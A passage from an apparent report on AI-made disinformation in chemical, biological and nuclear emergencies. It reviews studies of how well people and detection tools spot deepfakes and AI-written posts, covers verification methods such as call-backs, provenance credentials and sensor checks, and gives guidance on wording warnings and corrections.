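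Politics is the main exception to the pattern of fraud. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 of Full Fact's fact-checks and found that 71 concerned politics. The most common format among these was a video of a politician or other prominent figure announcing something untrue, the form a false evacuation order would also take. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 items could contribute to specific harms, and that too few people had believed another 24 for them to do so. Only 33 of the fact-checks had established with certainty that AI was involved, so some of the items may be fakes made without it.

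The closest known case from a CBRN emergency is a deepfake in which Uganda's former health minister appeared to close schools because of Ebola.

### How well do people recognise cloned voices and faces?

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether short recordings were real or fake, and compared the results with those from a 2021 round. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with silent five-second videos of people speaking in public, made by seven recent video generators. Most of their participants were technical students.

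| Test | Participants | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Voices, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Silent videos, 2026 | About 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every cell. Accuracy on voices varied widely between programs, and people recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for an impostor to use. Practice raised accuracy slightly, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15.

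Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues could tell fake videos from genuine ones to some extent, calling 52.6% of the fakes fake but only 24% of the genuine videos. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 64% of the time, so the study's description of the result for fake videos as near chance is slightly too pessimistic. The same people recognised about 70% to 75% of the fakes in two older collections, so fakes from the newer generators are harder to spot. For still pictures of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies and finds that untrained people were often close to guessing when the fakes were good.

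These tests measure whether people can tell if a voice is real, but someone taking a call usually wants to know whether it belongs to a particular person. In the experiment reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The typical participant said yes for 83.3% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone of the other speaker, compared with 11.1% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

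Listeners may be better at detecting a voice clone of someone they know well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its participants had never heard the speakers before, and that people remember the voices of partners and friends in much more detail. A nurse may therefore notice something odd about a clone of the local fire chief, but not about a clone of a scientist at the national laboratory.

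Relying on the ear would also lead staff to reject genuine calls. Imagine a control room that receives 200 genuine calls and one from a commercial voice clone, and whose staff perform as people did in the game:

Genuine calls rejected: 200 × 0.359 ≈ 72

Chance of accepting the clone: 1 − 0.613 ≈ 39%

Players of the game knew that about half of the recordings were fake, so real staff would reject fewer genuine calls than the players did, and would presumably accept more clones. Looking for visual mistakes is no more dependable. The FBI still tells people to watch for distorted hands and wrong shadows, but it also admits that AI-made content is often difficult to identify.

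### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. For example, the owner of a leaking chemical plant could call a worker's real video of the leak a deepfake. A resident who has seen many fakes may also reject a real warning even if nobody has called it fake.

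The most direct evidence comes from politics. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in which politicians falsely described true reports of their scandals as misinformation. These false claims won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so video may no longer give the same protection against them.

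Müller and Choong's results suggest that people increasingly doubt genuine voices. Their participants recognised fake voices about as well as players did in 2021, but called many more of the genuine ones fake. These results should be treated with some caution because the players chose to take part, the genuine recordings were probably not the same ones as in 2021, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, a voice-cloning company. The game also measured only suspicion, not whether anyone could exploit it.

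People who are deaf or hard of hearing may be more likely to reject genuine messages. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) reports a test with 80 people, of whom 49 were deaf, hard of hearing or used cochlear implants. Those 49 correctly judged whether clips were genuine 76.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for hearing participants, mainly because they rejected more of the genuine clips. Deaf residents might therefore disbelieve a real video warning, and might also be unable to follow it if it has no captions or sign language interpreter.

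Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a survey by Michael Hameleers and others in four countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who felt that others were deliberately deceiving them reported following official guidelines less. The survey cannot show whether suspicion made people less compliant, since people who dislike the rules may also be quicker to see deception.

People might also mistake a genuine evacuation order for a fake. Suppose chlorine is drifting towards a district of 2,000 people, and the mayor records a video telling them to leave. The mayor is tired, the light is poor, and someone comments that the mouth looks wrong and the video must be AI. If one resident in 20 believes the comment and stays, 100 people remain in the path of the gas, and fire crews have to go door to door without knowing which homes are still occupied. Others may leave ten minutes late because they stopped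 to check whether the video was real.

The comment's author only had to write one sentence. But people have always found reasons to disbelieve real warnings, and the crowd in Bunia did not need deepfakes to think the coffin was empty. The mayor's video would also rarely be the only sign of danger. A phone alert, a police officer at the door or a neighbour loading the car would probably persuade most people who doubted the video.

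### Calling back and asking questions

The FBI's main advice is to find the person's number independently and call it. An impostor can fake the number shown on a phone's screen, but this does not let them answer calls to the real number. In 2025, someone who sounded like Susie Wiles, then President Trump's chief of staff, contacted politicians and executives from a number that was not hers. Calling her usual number, rather than redialling the one in the message, would have exposed the fraud.

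Responders should have call-back numbers on paper before an emergency begins, because a hurried web search may lead to a false one. Numbers for duty desks are better than personal mobile numbers, since shifts change. Even then, the call may not get through, as in Hawaii. The person who answers may also not know about a change that a colleague ordered, so the check could wrongly discredit a genuine instruction. And if an intruder has taken over the official's phone or account, calling back reaches the intruder.

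Asking for an agreed code word is faster than hanging up and calling back. The FBI suggests code words for families, which are small enough to keep a secret. A hospital might have to share its word with dozens of people on three shifts, and others may overhear it when someone says it on an open line. Using each word only once prevents an overheard word from being reused, but staff have to keep a list at hand, and fire crews sent to help from another county may never have received it.

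People can check a caller's identity without any preparation by asking about something only the real person would know. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped an impostor who sounded like the company's chief executive by asking about a book the real chief executive had recommended (ITPro, *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*). This works only between people who have met and both know something that is not online, so it would not help a nurse and a duty officer who have never spoken before.

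### Official websites and accounts

Members of the public cannot phone the minister to check whether a message is real, so authorities usually direct them to official websites and accounts. WHO's *Cybersecurity* page advises anyone contacted by a person or organisation that appears to be WHO to verify the sender's identity before replying. The Philippine health department gave similar advice after the calls made in Mercado's name.

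A website's address is worth checking because anyone can copy a page's appearance. In September 2025 the FBI (2025) warned that people were copying its website for reporting internet crime, using addresses slightly different from the real one. Only government bodies in the United States can register an address ending in ".gov", which makes such copies easier to recognise. But the name on a messaging account doesn't show who owns it. The Washington Post reported that the person impersonating Rubio used the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" on Signal, where users can choose any name.

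Badges and account histories can mislead too. An account with a paid badge helped spread the false claim of an explosion at the Pentagon, and the false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. Official websites may also fail when people need them, as one did after the Pickering alert.

Agencies can announce in advance what they will never do. The US Department of Justice has said that its Criminal Division staff will not ask the public for money by text message, Signal or WhatsApp. An emergency service could announce that it never cancels an evacuation by social media alone. The rule would protect only people who had heard of it, and officials would have to follow it even when the approved channel was down.

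### Provenance credentials

Provenance credentials are signed data attached to a file that record where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organizations formed in 2021.

A health department could use a standard for recording a file's origin and edits when it makes a video in which its director explains how to wash after a chemical release. The department's software writes a record of when and how staff made the video, including any use of AI. It then adds a fingerprint of the pictures and sound and signs the record, much as alerting software signs a public alert. A certificate attached to the file names the department. If someone later trims the video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that refers to the first.

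Websites that support the standard may display a small "CR" symbol, which viewers can click to see who signed the file, when, and with which tools. On other sites, they would have to save the video and upload it to a checking service, which hardly anyone will do while deciding whether to leave home.

Many platforms compress uploaded files and discard the attached data, and a screenshot never contains that data. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube showed any information about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. A publisher can keep a copy of the record online and add a watermark that helps software find that copy, but this works only if the platform checks for the watermark.

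| What happened to the video | What a checking tool reports | What the viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The department published it, and nobody changed it | Valid, signed by the department | The department issued it |
| The department published it, and a platform stripped the data | No credentials | Nothing |
| Someone altered it without updating the record | The content does not match the signature | It has changed, perhaps only by compression |
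| An impostor made it without credentials | No credentials | Nothing |
| An impostor signed it under a similar name | Valid, signed by someone else | It is suspicious, if the viewer reads the name carefully |

Checking for credentials gives the same result for a genuine video that has lost them as for a fake that never had them. If viewers learned to distrust everything without credentials, they would reject many real warnings, including a firefighter's hasty phone video. Credentials are better at proving that something is genuine than at exposing fakes, so they could help an authority respond when someone calls its video a deepfake. Journalists could download the original from the authority's website, check its credentials and report what they found.

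Devices sometimes sign things they should not. In September 2025, Nikon withdrew the certificates for its cameras' credentials after a photographer found a way to make one of the cameras sign a picture it had not taken. C2PA credentials are also attached to files, so they cannot verify the caller on an ordinary phone call.

### A hospital has a few minutes to decide

Patients from a chemical leak are arriving at a hospital, where staff help them undress and wash outside before letting them in. A nurse answers a call from someone who sounds like the region's fire commander. The caller says the laboratory has identified the chemical, so patients don't need to wash and should go straight inside. This could be true, since instructions often change once a laboratory has results. The nurse could check by calling the control room, which would take about four minutes.

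Suppose that obeying a false instruction would harm 20 people, because contaminated patients would expose staff and others indoors, as happened at St. Luke's in Tokyo. Delaying a genuine one for four minutes would harm one person who needs treatment sooner. These numbers are illustrative. If *p* is the probability that the instruction is wrong, and the call back settles the matter, the expected harm is:

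Obey at once: 20 × *p*

Keep washing and call back: 1 × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p*, the chance of a false instruction, is 1/21, or about 5%. Above that, calling back is better. If the caller had instead warned that water was making the injuries worse, a delay might harm ten people, and waiting would be justified only if the nurse put the chance of a false instruction above 10/30, or about 33%.

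No such call with a cloned voice is known, so a nurse might reasonably put the chance of an impostor well below 5%. But the instruction could also be an honest mistake. For example, the commander might be thinking of another incident, or the nurse might have misheard. Calling back catches these errors too, so the case for doing it is stronger than the risk of deepfakes alone would make it.

The nurse should write down the instruction and the caller's name, say that the hospital will call back, and hang up. A supervisor then calls the control room, using the number on a printed list, while the other staff keep undressing and washing patients. If the control room confirms the change, they stop washing. If the control room staff know nothing about the call, they can check with the commander and warn other hospitals, which may have received the same call.

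If the line is busy, the supervisor can ask a fire officer at the hospital to check by radio, or phone a poison centre. The poison centre cannot identify the caller, but it may know whether the instruction makes sense for that chemical. If the supervisor cannot reach anyone, staff should follow the written procedure, unless they can see that washing is hurting people.

The hospital and the fire service need to agree on all this beforehand. Few nurses would find it easy to hang up on a commander during an emergency, and a real commander has to expect the call back and make sure someone answers.

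## Can detection tools find AI-made content quickly enough to help?

Hospital staff can't check a photograph from an unknown account by calling the sender back, as they can with a fire commander. Detection tools instead use the file itself to estimate whether AI made it. Most give a result within seconds or minutes, which is fast enough for almost any emergency, but the results are often wrong, especially for the kinds of files that circulate during emergencies.

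### How detectors work

A detector is usually a program trained on large collections of genuine and AI-made examples. It gives each new file a score and labels the file AI-made if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

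*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sorts video detectors by the evidence they use. Some search for faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Some learn which of a general image-recognition model's measurements differ between genuine and AI-made pictures. Others compare successive frames for unnatural movement. The newest use a model that handles both pictures and words, which can judge whether the scene makes sense and explain its verdict. Detectors for still images use much the same methods, apart from comparing frames. Audio detectors analyse the sound wave, or a chart of its frequencies over time, for traces of synthesis.

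Text gives a detector much less evidence. Language models write by predicting the next word, so they tend to choose words that another language model would also predict. Tools such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure this predictability and flag text that scores unusually high. Other tools learn from labelled examples or ask a chatbot who wrote the text. All of them work poorly on short factual posts, because a sentence giving the place and death toll of an earthquake is predictable whoever writes it.

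### How watermarks differ

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a picture's pixels in ways too small for people to see. A tool that reads watermarks does not have to infer a file's origin from its appearance, but it can recognise only output from systems that add the signal.

In text, the signal lies in the choice of words. Suppose that a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and that a model favours one group so that 70% of its words come from it. About 50% of the words in any other text would come from that group by chance. Software with the key counts the favoured words and compares the excess with the typical chance variation, which is √(number of words × 0.5 × 0.5):

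100 words: (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4

15 words: (10.5 − 7.5) ÷ 1.94 ≈ 1.5

Text without the watermark would reach a result of 4 about once in 30,000 times, so the longer text almost certainly carries the watermark. Text without it would reach 1.5 about once in 15 times, far too often to justify accusing anyone. SynthID uses a more elaborate version of this method, but it also needs enough words. A health leaflet may be long enough, but a false alert of one or two sentences probably is not.

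More companies now add watermarks to AI-generated pictures. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current image generator uses SynthID watermarks, as Google's generators do. But people can download other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, and leave out any watermark when they run them on their own computers.

People can also remove watermarks. Germani and Spitale cite attacks that erased up to 99% of the signal, and note that SynthID becomes much harder to detect after someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text. Forgers can also add a watermark to genuine material to discredit it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that attackers who know a system's inner workings can remove or forge such identifying signals more than 80% of the time. Most people who post a fake picture in a hurry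 will not try to do either, so finding a watermark is still good evidence that AI was involved, although the absence of one shows very little.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Detectors often do very well on the collections their developers use to test them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how they do on other material. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, drawn from 88 websites and including 52 languages. Nine freely available detectors that had scored AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on their original test data scored 0.43 to 0.63 on this collection.

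Commercial tools did better, and the best ones were right about 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the videos. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the results are a poor guide to how well the tools would judge a picture of a leaking tank with nobody in it. Even after the researchers retrained the video detectors on part of the collection, accuracy was about 35% lower for videos in which AI had changed something other than a face.

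One reason for the decline is that new generators leave different traces from old ones. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date if their training did not include new types of data. Another reason is that platforms compress uploaded videos by discarding fine detail that viewers will hardly miss, and many of the traces are in that detail. The video loses more detail each time someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

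Liu and colleagues measured the effect of new generators and subjects separately from the effect of compression. New generators and subjects alone lowered the AUC of a detector called Skyra-RL from 0.74 to 0.63. Another detector, WaveRep, started at 0.93 but was close to guessing after platforms had compressed the videos five times.

Ordinary editing also makes AI-made content harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues found that background music reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, and that text printed over an image reduced accuracy by 9%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which simple changes to picture quality caused most freely available detectors to fail. People routinely add captions and music to clips, so a hoaxer can benefit from these weaknesses without knowing anything about detection.

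### Results from 2026

Detectors were still unreliable in 2026 tests. Liu and colleagues ran 18 of them on 10,000 videos, including footage of crime, disasters and war. None caught more than 15% of the fakes when the threshold was set so that only 1% of genuine videos were wrongly flagged. The test was fairly harsh, since the researchers had compressed 60% of the videos at least five times. Detectors might do better on a clip that a resident sends straight to the fire service.

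*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a CBRN emergency. The researchers collected 1,830 genuine clips of events, in categories including industrial accidents and public health, and used nine generators to make 16,056 matching fakes. The average AUC across seven conventional detectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 63% of the time when genuine and fake clips were weighted equally. Models specially trained to spot AI-made video caught 46.0% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated sharing on social media.

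Fakes made from a genuine picture are particularly hard to detect. In Liang and colleagues' study, specially trained models caught 70.5% of the videos that one generator made from a written description alone, but only 42.7% of those it made from a real frame of the event. This is worrying for industrial accidents, because photographs of most large chemical plants are easy to find online.

AI-made still images were somewhat easier to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures, most of which had circulated with claims about real events. The best detector, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs. But 37% of the fakes were each missed by at least three-quarters of the detectors. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models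 out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 freely available methods on 2.6 million images and found that the best was right 75% of the time.

General-purpose models such as Gemini did well in Yu and colleagues' test partly because they had information about the news. One identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake using information that the sign had survived the fires. No model would have such information about a leak that began ten minutes ago. These models also relied on captions and visible watermarks, and missed many more fakes once the researchers cropped these out.

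Nearly every tool failed to detect small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of these pairs, most detectors classified both versions as real. In one case, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors distinguished the edited version from the original.

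Detection tools can also mistake genuine pictures for AI-made ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the war with Iran. Overall, the tools labelled 13% of them AI-made. When the researchers used AI to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds, the tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the edited versions. The sample is small, but many phones make similar edits automatically, so a tool could easily flag a resident's real picture of a gas cloud. One of the tools was Hive, which fact-checkers had used on the hantavirus rat video and the deepfake of Uganda's former health minister. During the war, people cited a Hive score of 96.9% as proof that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was fake.

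Detection looks most promising for audio. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools. The best audio detectors correctly identified both real voices and AI-made ones, even when the AI-made voices had been heavily altered. A control room that records its calls might therefore use such a tool to prompt staff to call back. A negative result would not be a good reason to skip the call back, since ordinary phone lines also discard much of the sound.

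### CrisisFake and disaster messages

In *CrisisFake* (September 2026), Zhou and Zhan tested whether text detectors could find AI-written posts about disasters. They started with 3,000 posts that people had written during nine events, including a refinery explosion in Venezuela, a train disaster in Canada and a severe haze in Singapore. They prepared four versions of each post, 12,000 texts in all.

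| Version | How Zhou and Zhan made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A person wrote it during the disaster | "In Mexico the number of victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319" |
| Proofread | AI corrected only mistakes | "grown up to" became "grown to" |
| AI-written | AI wrote a new post from a list of the facts | "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say" |
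| AI-written with emotion | AI added fear, sadness, anger or hope | The post now began "A worrying development:" |

The first two versions counted as human and the other two as AI-made. Zhou and Zhan tested OSM-Det, a detector trained on social media posts, along with Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and chatbots that they asked to name the author. They ran the last three methods with several language models, which gave 14 combinations.

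Hardly any of these detectors did better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.50. The 14 combinations had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52, and most rated AI-written posts slightly more human than the human-written ones. OSM-Det, with an AUC of 0.52, flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human-written ones at its normal setting.

Adjusting the thresholds did not help. Zhou and Zhan used posts from other disasters to choose thresholds that would wrongly flag about 5% of human posts. With these thresholds, the best of the 14 combinations caught 3.6% of the AI-made posts, and OSM-Det caught 10.4% while flagging 6.7% of the human ones. With a looser threshold, one chatbot flagged 99.7% of the AI-made posts but also 99.8% of the human ones.

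Proofreading posts with AI made little difference to how often detectors flagged them. In the detailed results for two of the language models, the detectors flagged between 1.5% and 2.5% of the original posts and between 1.3% and 2.5% of the proofread ones. This is reassuring for people who use AI to correct their spelling before asking for help. But the AI found nothing to correct in about half of the posts, so those pairs were identical, and the study did not test heavier editing or translation. Adding emotion, which a fake call for help would presumably contain, made more difference. Fast-DetectGPT, running with one of the models, caught 3.0% of the plain AI-written posts but only 1.1% of the emotional ones, although the facts were the same.

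When Zhou and Zhan retrained the last stage of OSM-Det on disaster posts, its AUC rose to 0.82, and it caught 28.1% of the AI-made posts while flagging only 1.7% of the human ones. But they found that much of this improvement came from accidents in how they had prepared the data. For example, the letters "RT," which mark a repost, stood alone in 10.8% of the AI-made posts and in none of the human ones. A simple program using only such marks and post length could separate original posts from plain AI-written ones with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers removed the marks and retrained OSM-Det, its AUC on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

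One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote all the AI-made posts, and the original posts are years old, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or events. But AI-written posts will probably still be hard to distinguish from proofread human ones. In 7% of the sets, the two were identical, and no tool that analyzes only the text can tell them apart.

### Calls for help on social media

These error rates matter because responders sometimes search social media for people in danger. Zhou and Zhan describe how messages with locations helped search and rescue teams after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. During Hurricane Harvey in Texas in 2017, flooded residents posted their addresses and asked for rescue. Researchers later built software that picks out such requests. Newer systems use language models to find reports of damage, such as broken gas pipes, then map and summarise them for the emergency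 services. During a chemical release, posts about a strange smell or burning eyes might show where the cloud has gone before crews measure it.

A detection tool could hide a real victim by wrongly flagging a call for help. For example, a family on the top floor of a building with chlorine in the stairwell might write a message in Somali, ask a chatbot to translate it, and post it with their address. If a filter removes the post because it looks AI-made, rescuers won't know to come.

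If a detector misses a fake, a team might put on protective suits and search an address where nobody needs help, using up their air supply while people elsewhere wait. Several fakes naming nearby streets could make one district look like the centre of the emergency. Zhou and Zhan conclude that responders may use a text detector as one uncertain signal among others, but should not let it decide which messages they see. When a post is flagged, a dispatcher could phone the person who posted it or look for a second report, and keep the post in the queue meanwhile.

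### Most flagged posts may be genuine

Even a much better detector would produce many false flags, because most posts are not AI-made. Suppose that responders collect 10,000 posts, of which 200 are AI-made. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

AI-made posts flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180

Human posts flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Total flagged: 180 + 490 = 670

AI-made share of flagged posts: 180 ÷ 670 ≈ 27%

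Nearly three in four of the 670 flagged posts are therefore human, even though the detector is right about 95% of human posts. If 100 of the human posts are calls for help, the detector will flag about five of them. Checking every flagged post at two minutes each would take one person more than 22 hours, or a team of ten more than two hours. The detector would still miss the other 20 AI-made posts.

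No detector in CrisisFake had error rates nearly as low as those in this example. The table applies two of the study's results to the same 10,000 posts.

| Detector | AI-made posts flagged | Human posts flagged | AI-made share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| OSM-Det, 5% threshold | 21 | 657 | 3% |
| OSM-Det, retrained on disaster posts | 56 | 167 | 25% |

Since 2% of the posts are AI-made, searching the posts that the standard OSM-Det flags would be hardly better than picking posts at random. The retrained version looks much more useful, but part of its success came from stray marks in the data, which a real collection of posts might not contain.

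### AI-made does not mean false

Germani and Spitale argue that AI authorship has no bearing on whether a text is true, so even a perfect detector would not show responders which posts to believe.

Suppose, using invented proportions, that 150 of the 200 AI-made posts are accurate, mostly translations and summaries, and that 5% of the 9,800 human posts are false. Deleting all the AI-made posts would remove 50 false posts and 150 accurate ones, and leave 490 false human posts in place. In a real case, even a perfect detector would not have flagged the WHO clip behind the false claim of 149 hantavirus cases, because the clip was genuine.

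### Checking the claim itself

Responders can often check whether the danger shown in a picture exists without finding out who made the picture. How long this takes depends mainly on the hazard. The times below are approximate.

| Claim | Useful check | Usual wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor is leaking | Fixed radiation monitors | Minutes to about an hour | A small release far from any monitor |
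| Radioactive material is in a particular street | A crew with a handheld meter | Travel time, then seconds | Some materials, if the crew has the wrong probe |
| A known gas is escaping from a plant | The plant's own sensors, then a crew with a gas meter | Minutes to half an hour | Gases that the meter has no sensor for |
| An unidentified chemical is in the air | Laboratory analysis of an air sample | Hours or longer | A cloud that has already moved on |
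| People have a dangerous infection | The hospital named in the claim, then a laboratory test | Minutes for the call, hours to days for the test | Infections too recent to show up |

Radiation is the easiest hazard to check. Germany alone has about 1,700 fixed monitors, and European countries share their readings online. If a video claims that a large radioactive cloud is crossing Bavaria, officials can check the readings about as fast as they could run an AI detector on the video, and the readings will show whether the cloud is real. Someone who understands the readings also has to explain them, as Poland's regulator did when rain raised them in Lublin. It helps to have readings from more than one organisation because monitors can fail. In 2021, intruders disabled more than 300 of the roughly 800 sensors in Spain's radiation warning network.

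When a chemical leak is reported, a tool for detecting AI-made content usually returns a result before a crew can reach the site. Phoning the plant may be nearly as quick, but the operator may not know about the leak yet or may not want to admit it. Once the crew arrives, a gas meter can show whether the gases it measures are present where the crew is standing. Identifying an unknown chemical can take much longer than responders can wait to protect people.

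Biological claims take longest to confirm. Air samplers that look for anthrax and similar agents in some American cities may need a day or more to produce a result, because staff have to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory. Tools that detect AI-made content are far faster. But many false claims about outbreaks name a hospital, an official or a school closure, which someone can check with one phone call. Checking the video that appeared to announce the closure of Uganda's schools required only an answer from the government.

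Geolocation means comparing the buildings, road signs and shadows in a picture with maps and satellite images, which may take an experienced person minutes or hours. This method is good at exposing old footage from somewhere else, which AI detectors pass as genuine. It has become less conclusive for AI-made pictures because some generators can now search the web for reference material. Wu and colleagues warn that a generator may put a real street sign into a scene that never happened. Several matching pictures are also weaker evidence than they used to be, since one person can produce a whole set showing the same people and place. A live traffic camera or a call to someone who lives on the street would be more convincing, but officials should not ask residents to go outside and look if the emergency involves an invisible gas.

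Suppose that a fire service receives a photograph of a leaking tank and thinks it equally likely to be genuine or AI-made. The officer on duty runs it through the best detector in Yu and colleagues' test, which caught 60% of fakes and flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs:

Chance that the photograph is genuine after an "AI-made" result: 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 60) ≈ 3%

Chance that it is AI-made after a "genuine" result: 40 ÷ (40 + 98.4) ≈ 29%

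An emergency service should send a crew with a gas meter whether the chance of a real leak beside people's homes is 3% or 71%, so the detector's result would not change the decision. The result might be more useful afterwards. If the crew found no leak and the tool had flagged the photograph, the service would have good reason to be more sceptical of the next picture from the same account.

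## What should authorities say, and when, to limit the damage?

When someone reports a gas leak, the fire service has to tell the neighbourhood something before its crew can take a meter reading. If it waits for the result, residents may get their first instructions from a stranger's post, but if it speaks at once, it may have to correct itself an hour later. Researchers studied this problem long before generative AI, and most of their advice still applies, because when officials answer people's questions in a warning, people have fewer questions left that they might find false answers to.

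### What a first warning should contain

A first warning should identify its sender, the danger and its possible effects on people, the danger's location, what to do, and when to do it. Sutton (2025) recommended these five items in a presentation to the European Emergency Number Association, drawing on Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen's 1990 model of the stages between receiving a warning and acting on it. A familiar source helps people believe a warning, and a street name helps them see whether they are at risk. Describing the hazard gives them a reason to act. If they know the danger is in the air, for example, they can see why they should close the windows.

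A large majority of American phone alerts lack at least one of the five items, according to *Content Mapping* by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, although earlier research found that complete messages help people decide how to protect themselves. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives the same list, and a FEMA training page adds how severe the impact could be and how likely it is. These lists largely go back to the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

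People who receive a short warning about a toxic cloud turn to neighbours and social media for the rest, but officials sometimes keep warnings short because they expect people to lose interest. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on nuclear accidents and concluded that people's response depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them.

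American phone alerts can hold 360 characters. This example, for an imaginary town, uses about 330:

> Harwick Fire Department: Chlorine gas is leaking from the water plant on Mill Road. It can burn your lungs. If you are between River Street and the railway, go indoors NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off fans and air conditioning. We do not know yet how long this will last. We will give the next update by 3:30 PM here and on Harwick Radio.

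The message names streets rather than giving a distance, since few people know whether they live within half a mile of the water plant. It also avoids official terms. According to PreventionWeb, a significant number of people could not say what "warning" and "order" required them to do in a wildfire evacuation.

Officers can prepare most of this wording in advance. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) provides ready-made phrases for 48 hazards and prompts for writing a message step by step. Officers still need to check that its examples fit the incident before sending them. The example for a "chemical release" tells people to stay indoors, while the one for a "hazardous materials release" lists the same symptoms but tells people to leave. Either could be right, but an officer who chose by title alone might send families into the gas. The "chemical release" example also omits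 closing the windows, although that instruction appears in the list of phrases for that hazard. Sutton and colleagues state that they have not tested the examples with the public.

### Saying what is not yet known

The CDC's manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* tells officials to be first, be right and be credible. Being first often conflicts with being right, so the manual advises officials to give the confirmed facts early, say what they do not know, and explain what they are doing to find out. Participants at an IAEA symposium agreed that communicators must balance speed with accuracy, and one warned that misinformation and disinformation will fill any gap.

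Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust somewhat at first. In five experiments with more than 5,000 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vague wording, such as saying that a figure could be higher or lower, lowered it more. "The gas should clear in two to four hours" is therefore better than "This may take some time," if the fire service has grounds for the estimate.

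Authorities who sound certain too early can lose trust when the facts change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed about 300 British adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. They then told everyone that the vaccine had worked less well than expected. Trust fell among people who had read the certain version, but not among those who had read the uncertain one. The experiment was small and nobody was in danger, but early information about a chemical release is more likely to change than information about a vaccine.

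When advice changes, the new message should repeat the old advice and explain the change. For example, authorities could write, "At 3 PM we told people between River Street and the railway to stay indoors. The wind has changed, so people on Canal Street should now stay indoors too." Without the explanation, someone who sees both messages might reasonably think one is fake.

### Correcting a false alert

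The corrections in Hawaii and Ontario were late partly because nobody had written one in advance. A correction needs much the same contents as a warning:

> Harwick Fire Department: There is no chlorine leak in Harwick. The 2:10 PM alert was false. Crews checked the water plant at 2:25 and found no gas. You can go outside and open windows. Call 911 only if someone needs help. We do not yet know who sent the alert. We will give the next update by 3 PM on Harwick Radio.

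The message explains how the fire service knows that there is no gas, because an intruder who sent a false alert might also send a false correction. It includes the line about 911 because many people in Hawaii called 911 even after the correction.

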